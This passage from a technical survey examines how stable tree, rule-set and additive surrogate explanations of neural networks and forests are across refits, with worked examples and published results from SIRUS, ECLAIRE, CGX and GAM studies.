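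The choice of distance affects which tree is most central. If two trees count as either identical or different, the central tree is one with the most common structure. With a graded distance, it can be a rarer tree. Suppose one student tree uses income and age, another uses income and rent, and a third uses all three features. The first two differ from each other in two features, but each differs from the third in only one, so the third is the most central. This is helpful here because the chosen tree includes both of the competing features, age and rent.

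Banerjee and colleagues applied the method, without a teacher model, to 500 trees that predicted which operation each of 1,507 kidney cancer patients received. Two of the most representative trees by feature use both split on tumor size, age, high blood pressure and other illnesses, but one had eight leaves and the other five. A tree that is central under this distance may therefore have an unusual shape, even though it uses typical features.

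Bertsimas and Digalakis combine centrality with accuracy. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two batches, and grow a collection of trees on bootstrap samples of one batch, with many settings for depth and leaf size.
2. Grow another collection in the same way on the full training data.
3. For each tree in the later collection, calculate its average path distance from the earlier trees and its accuracy on held-out data.
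4. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one of these measures without losing on the other, and choose among the rest.

Across six medical data sets, an average of about five trees remained to choose from. Bertsimas and Digalakis measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a tree assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. The most accurate of the remaining trees had an average AUC of 0.80 and a distance of 4.1% of the maximum, compared with 0.76 and 2.5% for the most stable. The headline result of 38% better stability for a 4.6% lower AUC comes from this comparison.

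The 38% compares two trees from the new procedure, so it does not measure the gain over ordinary practice. The most stable tree had a higher average AUC than an ordinary cross-validated tree on three of the six data sets, so Bertsimas and Digalakis's conclusion that it strictly dominates the ordinary tree is too strong.

The gain also looks smaller to someone reading the trees. Variation in feature importance fell by only 3.6%, and the number of different features that ever ranked in the top three fell from 7.7 to 7.3. The stable trees had 22% fewer nodes, which may explain part of the shorter distance. The reported distances are measured from the same earlier trees used for the selection, so they do not show how often a rerun would select the same tree.

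These trees were trained on real outcomes. To use the procedure on a fixed network, an analyst would replace both collections with students fitted to fresh pseudo-samples. Choosing a central student averages out much of the randomness in those samples and in the student's seed, but the choice still varies with the collection. If half the students split on income at the root and half on rent, the central student in the next collection may well split on the other variable. Selecting a center works much like a vote, so it probably wastes queries on near ties, as the vote among stumps does.

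Central selection could do harm after the teacher is retrained. If a bank chose the student of its new network that was closest to last year's students, its published explanation would change little from year to year, which could hide a real change in the network.

### Building a representative tree

An artificial representative tree is a new tree built from the splits of a collection of trees, whereas a central tree has to be one of the trees in the collection. In *Beyond Point Prediction*, Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) make a stump from every split in a random forest and keep the one with the smallest average distance from the forest's trees. They then repeatedly add the split that reduces this distance most, until no split reduces it further.

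In their main experiments, the distance between two trees is the number of features that only one of them uses. If a share $q$ of the forest's trees use a feature, including it in the new tree adds $1-q$ to the average distance, and leaving it out adds $q$. Including it therefore gives a lower average distance only if more than half of the forest's trees use it. The selected features are stable because the new tree is in effect the result of a majority vote on each feature, subject to a minimum leaf size.

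One experiment used health survey data from 3,683 American adults, with a measure of long-term blood sugar as the outcome. It consisted of 200 fits, each on about 60% of the data and with its own forest. The representative trees used the same seven features in every fit, so their choice of features stayed the same even when the forest was retrained. Ordinary trees of similar size always used the forest's two most frequent features and never its two least frequent, but varied in the rest.

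The representative trees used more consistent features than ordinary trees on almost all of 21 benchmark data sets. In five simulations, they clearly did so only when there were many weak effects or a mixture of binary and continuous features. Their predictions were more stable than ordinary trees' predictions in the simulations but less stable on the benchmarks, and ordinary trees predicted slightly better on some data sets.

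Part of the advantage comes from Mairhöfer and colleagues measuring stability with the same kind of distance that they minimized. When they built the trees to match the forest's predictions instead, the trees' features varied more and their predictions slightly less. The feature-based distance also ignores thresholds and the order of the splits. The study compared predictions with real outcomes, so it does not show how faithfully the trees copied the forest.

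A neural network contains no splits to collect, so an analyst would first have to fit, say, 100 ordinary students to it and build the representative tree from those. If 60% of all possible students use rent, then rent will appear in a majority of the 100 about 97% of the time. If 50% do, it will be included only about half the time. The method would remove most of the randomness in which features appear, except for features that about half of the students use. Nobody appears to have tested this with a neural teacher.

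### Predicting a tree from the weights

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, explain a network without querying it. They generate many artificial data sets and train a small network on each. They then train another network, called an I-Net, to convert a small network's weights into the features, thresholds and leaf probabilities of a tree. The I-Net's training error is the mismatch between the tree and the small network on that small network's training data. Afterwards, the analyst feeds in the weights of the network to be explained and gets a tree in one step.

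The teachers in this study were neural networks trained on eight real data sets. For comparison, Marton and colleagues fitted ordinary trees to 10,000 inputs generated without using the real data. Over ten trials, the I-Net's fidelity did not vary.

| Way of getting the tree | Average fidelity | Breast cancer (diagnostic) | Heart disease | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-Net | 86.2% | 80.4 ± 0.0 | 73.3 ± 0.0 | 75.8 ± 0.0 |
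| Fitted to uniform inputs | 72.8% | 37.9 ± 15.6 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 74.8 ± 0.1 |
| Fitted to normal inputs | 59.7% | 33.4 ± 5.4 | 80.3 ± 7.7 | 34.3 ± 20.3 |

The rows for fitted trees are rare direct evidence of fitting variance with neural teachers. Only the generated points changed between trials, yet the standard deviation of fidelity on real cases reached 20 percentage points. In the earlier experiments with forests, fidelity hardly changed between refits. The results probably differ because the generated points here lay far from the real cases, and the trees differed most where there were few generated points. An analyst who generates points by adding noise to real records should see much less variation.

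The zeros for the I-Net are less impressive than they look because a trained I-Net is a fixed formula, so the same weights always give the same tree, just as the same seed does. The randomness is instead in the I-Net's own training, which depends on the artificial data sets, the small networks and a random start. Marton and colleagues do not report how much the trees change if another I-Net is trained from scratch. They do show that fidelity depends heavily on how the artificial data are generated. With an older method, average fidelity was 50.7% instead of 86.2%, and on one set of loan data it was 13% instead of 100%.

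Using the weights also introduces a kind of instability that query-based methods do not have. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes. The units in a layer of five can be ordered in 120 ways. An I-Net that takes the weights as an ordered list may produce a different tree for each ordering, whereas a tree fitted to the network's outputs would not change. An analyst can check for this with little computation by shuffling the hidden units and comparing the resulting trees.

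## Stable rule sets drawn from tree ensembles

A tree can test only one feature at its root, even when income and rent are nearly tied for the best split, but a set of rules can include both. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *SIRUS* (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set), which grows thousands of small randomized trees and keeps the rules that recur in many of them. They designed it for ordinary data, without a teacher network, but the same steps work on a network's outputs.

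### From a forest to a short list

1. Divide each numerical feature at its deciles. Trees may split only at these nine thresholds.
2. Grow several thousand trees, each two levels deep and on its own random sample of the data. At each split, consider only a random third of the features.
3. For every node, record the path of tests that leads to it, and count the share of trees that contain each path.
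4. Keep the paths whose share exceeds a threshold $p_0$, and turn each into a rule with one output if its tests hold and another if they do not.
5. Remove any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. The six nodes below the root of a two-level tree leave only three rules.
6. Combine the remaining rules into one prediction.

The classification version averages the rules. For numerical outputs, *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) adds an intercept and gives each rule a non-negative weight fitted by ridge regression.

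The difference matters for a network's probabilities. Suppose SIRUS keeps three rules for the toy loan network. The first gives 0.75 for a missed payment and 0.15 otherwise. The second gives 0.55 for low income and 0.35 otherwise. The third gives 0.90 when both conditions hold and 0.30 otherwise.

| Missed a payment | Low income | Network | Average of rules | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
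| no | no | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| yes | no | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Averaging ranks the applicants correctly but pulls every prediction towards the middle, and the third applicant drops below 0.5. The regression version, with weights of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.33 and an intercept of −0.30, reproduces the network's predictions exactly if the ridge penalty is negligible. It is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to match the network's probabilities.

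Limiting the trees to two levels usually makes little difference. With 100 features there are about a thousand possible rules with one test, a few million with two and around ten billion with three, so hardly any three-test rule recurs often enough to pass the threshold. When Bénard and colleagues allowed a third level, three-test rules appeared on only four of 19 data sets and clearly improved accuracy on one. SIRUS would still be a poor surrogate for a network that depends on a three-way interaction.

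### Why counting is steadier than choosing

In the earlier near tie, a split chosen from 1,000 points used income 74% of the time and rent 26%, so a single tree has one or the other at the top. If an analyst grows 10,000 trees, each on its own 1,000 points and with both features available, income is at the top of about 74% of them and rent about 26%. These shares have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, so with a threshold of 5% both rules enter the list on every refit. Both would also enter if the tie were exact, because each split would then top about half the trees.

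This works only if the trees are trained on largely different data. If every tree uses a bootstrap sample as large as the pseudo-sample, they all reflect the same chance variation in that pseudo-sample. When two splits are exactly tied, the share of trees that use the first is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If each tree is instead trained on 1,000 points drawn from a pseudo-sample of 100,000, the share stays between about 42% and 58% in 95% of refits.

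Restricting thresholds to deciles is just as important, because without a fixed grid, thresholds on continuous features would differ from tree to tree and hardly any path would recur. The grid also avoids the slow convergence of thresholds under a smooth network. Bénard and colleagues found that it barely affected a forest's accuracy, whereas allowing only the median as a threshold reduced it markedly on several data sets. A side effect is that some rules are near-duplicates. A list for ozone levels in Los Angeles, for example, contains rules for temperatures below 65°F and below 70°F, because the better cut varies from tree to tree.

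### The cut-off and the number of trees

SIRUS still makes a yes-or-no choice at the frequency threshold, and near ties return there. If a rule's true frequency is $p$ and the forest has $M$ trees, the chance of losing the rule is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{dropped})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{(p_0-p)\sqrt M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right).$$

If the threshold is 5% and a rule's true frequency is 5.5%, the rule will appear in an average of 55 out of 1,000 trees, with a standard deviation of 7, and it must appear in more than 50 to be kept. The formula gives a 24% chance of dropping it, and the exact binomial gives 27%. With 10,000 trees, the chance falls to 1.4%. Two runs would disagree about whether to keep the rule 39% of the time with the smaller forest and 3% with the larger one.

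Bénard and colleagues let the software choose the number of trees. Let $s_j$ be the estimated chance that a run selects path $j$. The expected share of selected paths that a second run on the same data would not reproduce is about

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sum_j s_j(1-s_j)}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The forest stops growing when $\varepsilon$, averaged over a range of possible thresholds, falls below 5%. That usually takes roughly 5,000 trees, about ten times as many as accurate prediction requires.

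The criterion limits the average disagreement but not the risk for each rule. If nine rules are certain to pass and the tenth is the borderline rule above, $\varepsilon$ is only 2% at 1,000 trees, even though the tenth rule is absent in more than a quarter of runs. An auditor should therefore check the frequency of each important rule separately.

Growing more trees also removes only the forest's own randomness. A new pseudo-sample changes the true frequencies, and we cannot measure that change by growing more trees on the old sample.

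### Asymptotic stability

To compare two lists of rules $A$ and $B$, Bénard and colleagues use the Dice-Sorensen index,

$$S=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

Two lists of ten rules with eight in common score 0.8 on this index, compared with a Jaccard coefficient of 8/12, or 0.67. The index ignores rule order, which is harmless here because SIRUS, unlike a falling rule list, combines all its rules.

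Their theorem concerns two runs on independent samples of size $n$. As $n$ grows, $S$ converges in probability to 1 under four conditions:

- Each tree uses $a_n$ points, where $a_n$ grows without limit but $a_n/n$ shrinks to zero.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The features have a strictly positive joint density, and each feature's own density is continuous, bounded and positive.
- The threshold $p_0$ does not equal the limiting frequency of any path.

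One condition of the theory ensures that the trees are trained on largely different data, and another rules out an exact tie at the threshold. The regression version also needs a bounded output and a positive ridge penalty. The theory assumes that each tree draws its points without replacement, but the published algorithm draws them with replacement.

The result gives no rate, so an analyst cannot use it to choose the size of the pseudo-sample. It also seems to miss one kind of tie. When two rules are interchangeable, the procedure keeps the more frequent one, so an exact tie between their limiting frequencies could prevent the list from stabilizing. The proof for the regression version treats the removal of redundant rules as unproblematic because that step is deterministic.

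### Stability and accuracy on real data

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with CART and with two older methods that also draw rules from many trees. RuleFit takes its rules from boosted trees and selects among them with the lasso. Node harvest takes nodes from a random forest and weights them by minimizing squared error, with the constraint that the weights are non-negative and sum to one over the nodes covering each training case. The table averages the published results over 19 classification and eight regression data sets, from experiments that did not use a teacher model.

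| Method | Rules (class.) | Stability (class.) | Error, 1 − AUC | Rules (regr.) | Stability (regr.) | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 14 | not given | 0.47 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 33 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 38 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.09 | – | – | 0.35 |

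The gain in stability over RuleFit and node harvest is large. Binning the data into deciles does not explain it, because the other methods also received binned data for the stability scores. Bénard and colleagues attribute RuleFit's instability to the lasso. Rules from the same trees are strongly correlated, and the lasso tends to keep one rule from a correlated group and drop the rest, much as CART picks one of several nearly tied splits.

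The comparison with CART is less one-sided. CART was often more stable than SIRUS on data sets where two to four rules were enough, and it had a perfect score on two of them. SIRUS's highest score in regression, 0.96, came from a list that usually had only one rule and predicted worse than CART. Short lists also partly explain SIRUS's lower accuracy. On Boston house prices, its six rules left 30% of the variance unexplained, while a list of about 50 rules left 20% and a random forest left 13%.

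These scores probably overstate how well lists from independent samples would agree, because the training sets came from ten-fold cross-validation and overlapped heavily, as they did in Guidotti and Ruggieri's tests. For regression, Bénard and colleagues also chose $p_0$ partly to make stability high, although tuning a single number allows little overfitting.

### Growing the forest on a network's outputs

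To apply SIRUS to a network, the analyst computes the deciles once from the real records, generates inputs, collects the network's probabilities for them, and runs the regression version of SIRUS on these inputs and probabilities. The algorithm does not require noisy labels or real outcomes.

Most of the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. Probabilities are bounded, and adding Gaussian noise to randomly chosen records gives independent inputs whose numerical features have a positive density everywhere. The theorem does not cover categorical features, although the software accepts them. The analyst controls $n$ and can make it large relative to the sample for each tree, which is rarely possible with real data. Growing 10,000 trees on 1,000 new points each would take ten million queries, but drawing each tree's 1,000 points from one pseudo-sample of 100,000 approximates this with a hundredth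 of the queries.

Only the stability of the list carries over, and only for one network and one input generator. The theorem does not guarantee fidelity or cover retraining the network. The list also depends on the number of points per tree. In the example, increasing this number from 1,000 to 10,000 would reduce the share of trees with rent at the top from 26% to about 2%, which is below a 5% threshold. Both lists would be reproducible, so the analyst should report the number of points per tree along with the threshold.

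SIRUS's rules can still be misleading when features are correlated, since it may list rent on every refit even if the network uses only income. Irrelevant features are a smaller problem. When Bénard and colleagues added three shuffled copies of every feature, stability stayed almost the same on seven of the eight data sets (the exception was the data set with a single rule).

No published study seems to have tested SIRUS on a neural network. The closest is the comparison of 12 methods mentioned earlier, in which Mairhöfer and colleagues trained SIRUS on the predictions of random forests. They used it only for regression and with the default of ten rules. They did not measure whether refits gave the same rules, and they left explanation stability for future work.

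### What each method preserves

The comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues is useful for a different question, which is what a surrogate keeps of its teacher, here the forest. They compared each surrogate's predictions with the forest's, and the features it used with those in the forest's trees. One of the methods, inTrees, takes paths directly from the forest's trees, removes unnecessary conditions and builds an ordered list by repeatedly adding the rule with the lowest error on the cases not yet covered. It measures that error against real outcomes rather than the forest's predictions.

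| Method | Needs the teacher's own trees? | Main result with random-forest teachers |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | no | closest predictions on 23 of 28 regression data sets |
| SIRUS | no | second to the most representative tree on features used, for regression |
| Node harvest | no | good on both counts in simulations, but ran on only 13 of 28 regression data sets |
| RuleFit | no | best on one interaction problem, weak with many classes |
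| inTrees | yes | closest predictions on average for classification |
| Most representative tree | yes | closest match on features used, often poor predictions |
| Artificial representative tree | yes | fewest splits |

Results for predictions and for features often conflict. In simulations with linear effects, a linear model copied the forest's predictions very well but used rather different features. In a noisy digit-recognition task, a tree that Mairhöfer and colleagues trained on the real outcomes, without using the forest, matched the forest's predictions most closely.

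The four methods that do not need the teacher's trees can be applied unchanged to a network, although their ranking may change. For the other three, the analyst would first have to copy the network into a forest, which adds another approximation. The score for features used has no direct equivalent for a network, which has no splits to compare. Users also have to install archived versions of node harvest, inTrees and SIRUS, because the main archive of R software removed the first in 2022 and the other two in January 2026 over unresolved technical problems.

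### Rule extractors built for networks

Researchers have also designed rule extractors specifically for neural networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, defines the consistency of these extractors as how closely the rules' predictions agree across training sessions of the network. This definition combines fitting variance with network variance and does not compare the content of the rules.

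*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which uses the network's hidden layers as well as its outputs. For each layer, it grows a tree that predicts the network's output from the activity of the hidden units. For each rule in that tree, it then fits a second tree to express the whole rule in terms of the original features. The older methods DeepRED and REM-D work backwards one layer at a time and translate each condition in a rule separately.

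Each of the five folds had its own training data and network. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the number of rules across folds. In the last column, the C5.0 tree algorithm was trained only on the network's outputs.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | C5.0 on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated XOR | 87 ± 16 | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 9,150 ± 16,010 | 1 ± 0 |
| Breast cancer receptor status | 48 ± 15 | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 4,141 ± 8,023 | 22 ± 3 |
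| Breast cancer tissue type | 30 ± 12 | 71 ± 50 | 599 ± 355 | 13 ± 3 |
| Gamma-ray detection | 396 ± 75 | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 58 ± 4 |

On the XOR task, the standard deviation of REM-D's rule count across the five folds is almost twice the mean, which is possible only if one fold produced most of the rules. That fold must have produced roughly 15,000 rules, and the other four a few hundred each on average.

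The REM-D paper suggested that some random starting points give networks whose hidden layers are harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead blame the translation step, which handles each condition of a rule separately. If a rule has three conditions and each becomes five rules in the layer below, there are 125 combinations. If a slightly different tree gives ten rules per condition, there are 1,000. ECLAIRE translates the whole rule at once, so the numbers add instead of multiplying.

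Their explanation is the more convincing one for the size of the spread, because ECLAIRE varied far less on the same tasks with networks of the same design. It leaves open where the initial differences come from, since data and network changed together in every fold. Reading the hidden layers may also add some variation. On all five real data sets in the study, the number of rules varied less, relative to its mean, for C5.0 on the network's answers than for ECLAIRE. (The single XOR rule is an empty one that gives every input the same answer.)

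In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) kept the network and the data fixed and changed only the extractor's seed. ECLAIRE produced different rule sets, which is direct evidence of fitting variance with a neural teacher. Their own method, CGX, returned the same set every time. CGX replaces the trees with column generation, an optimization technique that searches a very large space of possible rules and penalizes long ones.

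The identical rule sets are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. CGX received the same inputs and labels on every run, and its solution does not depend on a random start, so repeating it is much like rerunning a method with a fixed seed. Hemker and colleagues did not test it on a new sample labelled by the same network. When the data split and the network both changed, the simpler version of CGX produced 3.6 ± 1.8 rules on the XOR task and 5.2 ± 1.9 for breast cancer tissue type. Relative to the mean, its rule count varied more than ECLAIRE's on XOR and slightly less on tissue type. CGX's rule sets are much shorter, though, so an analyst can compare them by eye.

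Later work has not settled whether the extracted rules are stable. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports results that vary less across five folds than ECLAIRE's, though with slightly lower peak accuracy. It also gives the share of extracted rules that use each feature, but these shares can stay the same while the rules change.

Extractors that use a language model to write the rules add another source of randomness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained networks to follow known rules and ran the same extractor five times on each of two of them. All five runs recovered the first network's rule, which was a single test on a car's year. The second network's rule was a tree over fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and both the recovered rule and its accuracy changed from run to run. The extractor saw only ten labelled examples, along with other information about the network. Many different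 trees over three features can fit ten examples, so some of this variation might disappear if the extractor could query the network more often.

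## How the curves of an additive student vary

An additive student has a separate shape function for each feature, so it can use both income and rent instead of selecting one. The shapes of these curves change between refits, including how much of a shared effect each curve captures.

These changes are gradual if the analyst fixes two things in advance. One is the basis, the set of simple functions from which the student builds its curves. The other is the penalty on rough curves. Fitting by squared error then comes down to one formula for the coefficients,

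$$\hat\beta=\Big(\tfrac1n B^{\top}B+\lambda P\Big)^{-1}\tfrac1n B^{\top}y,$$

where $B$ holds the values of the basis functions at the generated inputs, $y$ holds the pseudo-labels, $P$ measures roughness and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. A slightly different pseudo-sample gives slightly different coefficients, whereas a tree can jump to another feature. The student's seed has no effect, because the formula has only one answer.

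Jumps return when the student can also use interaction terms, because someone has to choose which pairs of features to include. These terms are often needed. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trained an additive student to copy a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals. The student's root-mean-square error on the real rentals was 0.98, and adding pairs of features reduced it to 0.60. The network's error was 0.38.

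### One effect shared between two curves

Suppose the network's output is $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ is income. Rent, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.99 with income, and both have variance 1. A student that splits the effect equally predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$, and its squared error is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\right)=\frac{2-2(0.99)}{4}=0.005.$$

That student has an $R^2$ of 99.5%, although half of its explanation concerns a feature that the network ignores.

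The correlation alone does not make the fit unstable. If the network's output is exactly $x_1$ and the student uses straight lines without a penalty, a handful of points is enough to recover slopes of 1 and 0. Instability needs something that the student cannot express. Suppose the output is really $x_1+0.3\,x_3x_4$, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent of each other and of the first two features, with mean 0 and variance 1. No sum of separate curves can reproduce the product, so it leaves a residual with a standard deviation of 0.3. The residual is not random, but each pseudo-sample pairs different values of $x_3x_4$ with different gaps between income and rent, which has the same effect on the slopes as noise. The standard error of each slope is

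$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n(1-0.99^2)}},$$

or 0.067 at 1,000 points and 0.0067 at 100,000. At 1,000 points, the slope for rent falls between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of refits and is negative in half of them. One refit would show that rent raises the output, and the next that it lowers it.

A penalty makes the slopes steadier but moves them away from their true values. Adding 0.01 times the sum of the squared slopes to the mean squared error shifts a quarter of the estimated effect onto rent. The table compares four ways of estimating the slopes, with standard errors at 1,000 points.

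| Method | Slope for income | Slope for rent |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | 1.00 ± 0.067 | 0.00 ± 0.067 |
| Both together, with the small penalty | 0.75 ± 0.034 | 0.25 ± 0.034 |
| Both together, features drawn independently | 1.00 ± 0.009 | 0.00 ± 0.009 |
| One feature at a time | 1.00 ± 0.009 | 0.99 ± 0.010 |

The last row corresponds to a marginal plot, which shows the network's average output among inputs with a given rent. The plot is very stable. It is nearly as steep for rent as for income because tenants with high rents have high incomes.

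The same two features can also make the choice of interaction term unstable. If the network's output also contains $0.1\,x_1x_3$ and the student may include only one pair, the pair of rent and $x_3$ fits almost as well as the correct pair, $x_1$ and $x_3$. With the same residual, the student picks the wrong pair about 23% of the time at 1,000 points and 1% at 10,000.

### Independent inputs ask a different question

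Drawing income and rent independently removes the ambiguity, as the third row shows. Each slope then describes how the network's output changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. With real inputs, the student instead describes how the output varies among real applicants, whose data provide little information about the separate effects of income and rent.

The first question has a definite answer for any network, but the answer may depend on inputs that were absent from the network's training data. Income and rent differ by less than 0.28 in 95% of real pairs, but in only about 16% of independently drawn pairs. Suppose one network computes $x_1$ and another computes $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Their outputs have a root-mean-square difference of 0.07 on real applicants, so training would barely distinguish them. On independent inputs the difference is 0.71, and the first network's student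 has slopes of 1 and 0, while the second's has slopes of 0.5 and 0.5. The students' slopes correctly reflect the difference between the networks, but that difference may matter little for real applicants.

Adding noise to real records gives intermediate results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature lowers the standard error from 0.067 to 0.048, and noise of 0.5 lowers it to 0.014. Some of the stability gained from a noisier generator therefore comes from estimating a different curve.

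### Where interactions end up

An additive student does not simply leave interactions out. Tan and colleagues describe the result as the best additive approximation of the interaction, which the student adds to the curves, plus a residual of pure interaction. If the features are independent, the curve for feature $i$ is

$$h_i(x_i)=\mathbb E[f(x)\mid x_i]-\mathbb E[f(x)],$$

so any part of an interaction that does not average out over the other features becomes part of the curve.

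One test used a network trained on a known formula whose features were uniform between −1 and 1. One term in the formula was $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. Averaged over $x_3$, this equals $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which has a sharp peak at $x_4 = 0$, and the student's curve for $x_4$ showed that peak. Another term, $x_1x_2$, averages to zero over either feature, so it changed neither feature's curve. If $x_2$ had ranged from 0 to 1 instead, the same term would have added 0.5 to the slope of the curve for $x_1$.

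The students' error against this network was 0.35, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for a network trained on a formula without interactions. The largest interaction, $x_1x_2$, was not visible in the curves, but it has a standard deviation of 0.33 and so explains nearly all of the 0.35 error.

If the student does include an interaction term, an effect can move between that term and the curves without changing any prediction. Here are three exact descriptions of the toy loan network from the first section:

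| Convention | Effect of a missed payment | Effect of low income | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from an applicant with neither | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 if both apply |
| Start from an applicant with both | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 if neither applies |
| Purified, four rows weighted equally | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 if both or neither apply, otherwise −0.05 |

Low income adds 0.10, 0.30 or 0.20 to the risk, depending on the convention. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, recommend the last version. They define a pure interaction as the part of the output that no function of fewer features can explain. Their algorithm moves everything else into the curves. For the first row of the table, it works like this:

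1. The interaction table contains 0.20 for applicants with both conditions and zero elsewhere. Among applicants who missed a payment it averages 0.10, so the algorithm subtracts 0.10 from that row of the table and adds it to the effect of a missed payment.
2. The table now averages −0.05 for applicants without low income and 0.05 for those with it. The algorithm moves these amounts to the effect of income.
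3. Every row and column of the table now averages zero. The algorithm centres the two effects and adds their means to the baseline.

The usual convention of centring each term to average zero is not enough, because after the first step the interaction table already averages zero overall but still contains part of the effect of income.

With equal weights one pass is enough, and with unequal weights the unpurified remainder at least halves on each pass. The weights also change the purified effects. If 70% of applicants have neither condition and each of the other three groups makes up 10%, the effects are 0.57 and 0.17 instead of 0.60 and 0.20. When Lengerich and colleagues copied COMPAS, which is a commercial score of reoffending risk and not a neural network, the choice of weights clearly changed the strength of the effects. In a model of California house prices that had no teacher, the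 unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, while the purified interaction placed them on land.

An analyst should purify every refit of a distilled student with the same weights before comparing curves, because otherwise two students with identical predictions could appear to disagree. The purification algorithm requires a student that is constant within bins, such as one made of small trees. It can also make the curves look rougher, because it moves noise that was hidden in the interaction tables into the curves. It does not help with income and rent, whose separate effects remain poorly determined.

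### Bands from refits

To show how much a curve varies, an analyst can fit the student to, say, 100 fresh pseudo-samples and centre the curves in the same way. The analyst then marks the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves at each value of the feature. Each edge of that range depends on only two or three of the 100 curves. A band of two standard deviations either side of the mean is steadier if the curves are roughly normally distributed.

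Each band describes a single feature, so it doesn't show how the curves vary together. In the income and rent example, the slopes each vary by ±0.13 at 1,000 points, but their sum varies by only ±0.02, because refits with a larger slope for rent have a smaller one for income. Adding the upper edges of both bands gives a total slope of 1.26, which practically no refit would produce. Plotting the sum of the two curves along realistic combinations of income and rent avoids this mistake.

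The band also applies to only one value of the feature at a time. If a curve varied independently at 20 values, about 64% of refits would fall outside a 95% band at one or more of them. A small bump may recur in every refit even if it stays inside the band at every point, so it also helps to draw some of the individual curves.

A curve can have a narrow band and still be wrong. With the small penalty, the band for rent runs from about 0.18 to 0.32 and excludes the true value of zero. For a network that computes $x_1x_2$ with independent, centred features, both curves are flat and a large pseudo-sample makes their bands very narrow, yet the output depends entirely on those features. The band describes uncertainty about the average effect, not the spread of individual cases around it. A band from different seeds on a single pseudo-sample also omits the sampling error, and would have zero width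 for a student with a fixed basis and penalty.

### Additive students of neural networks

Tan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on tabular data. Their main teachers had two hidden layers of 512 units each, and they distilled each teacher into two kinds of additive student, one with curves built from splines and the other with curves built from averaged small trees. On five data sets, the two kinds had almost the same fidelity and generally similar curves, though the tree-based curves were slightly more jagged where data were sparse. This similarity is encouraging because the two fitting algorithms are quite different.

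The errors barely varied either, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 in fidelity for these students. But the curves can vary even when the errors don't, because a student can shift an effect from income to rent with almost no loss of fidelity. Temperature and "feeling" temperature are a similar pair in the bicycle data, with a correlation of 0.988. The student's error against the network was 0.92 on those data. If the two curves were straight lines and the residual behaved like ordinary noise, each slope would have a standard error of roughly 0.055 per standard deviation of temperature with the roughly 11,900 training records. The standard error would be 0.008 for a feature uncorrelated with the others. Training on a million generated inputs with the same correlation would reduce the 0.055 to 0.006.

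In one experiment, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals in the data whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, retrained the network and fitted a new student. The expected bump appeared in the curve for temperature, but a second one appeared in the curve for feeling temperature, which they had not altered. They conclude that additive explanations spread an effect over correlated features. The second bump could also come from the network, which may have learned to use both temperatures. Varying feeling temperature in the network's input while holding temperature fixed would show whether it had.

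### When equally accurate models disagree

Additive models fitted directly to data, with no neural network involved, can disagree much more. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for fitting generalized additive models (GAMs), the statistical name for sums of curves. On records of Florida defendants, three of the models ranked reoffenders almost equally well, with AUCs of 74.2% to 74.5%. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, but a boosted-tree model showed none. The spline model's predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, which had no effect in a third model that favours flat curves.

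Much of the disagreement over race comes from how the algorithms treat correlated features. The boosted model always improved the curve of whichever feature reduced the error most, so strong features absorbed the effects of weaker ones. A version that worked through the features in turn gave race a clear effect, with nearly the same accuracy. Either model could be perfectly reproducible, so an auditor who refits only the boosted model could see a flat curve for race every time and might take it as a fact about the teacher.

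Chang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles distillation. They fitted additive models to real records, used those models to create new labels, and checked which algorithms recovered the original curves. An algorithm generally did best on labels from a model of its own kind. When a smooth spline had generated the labels, the tree-based models still showed abrupt changes in risk at blood pressures of 175 and 225.

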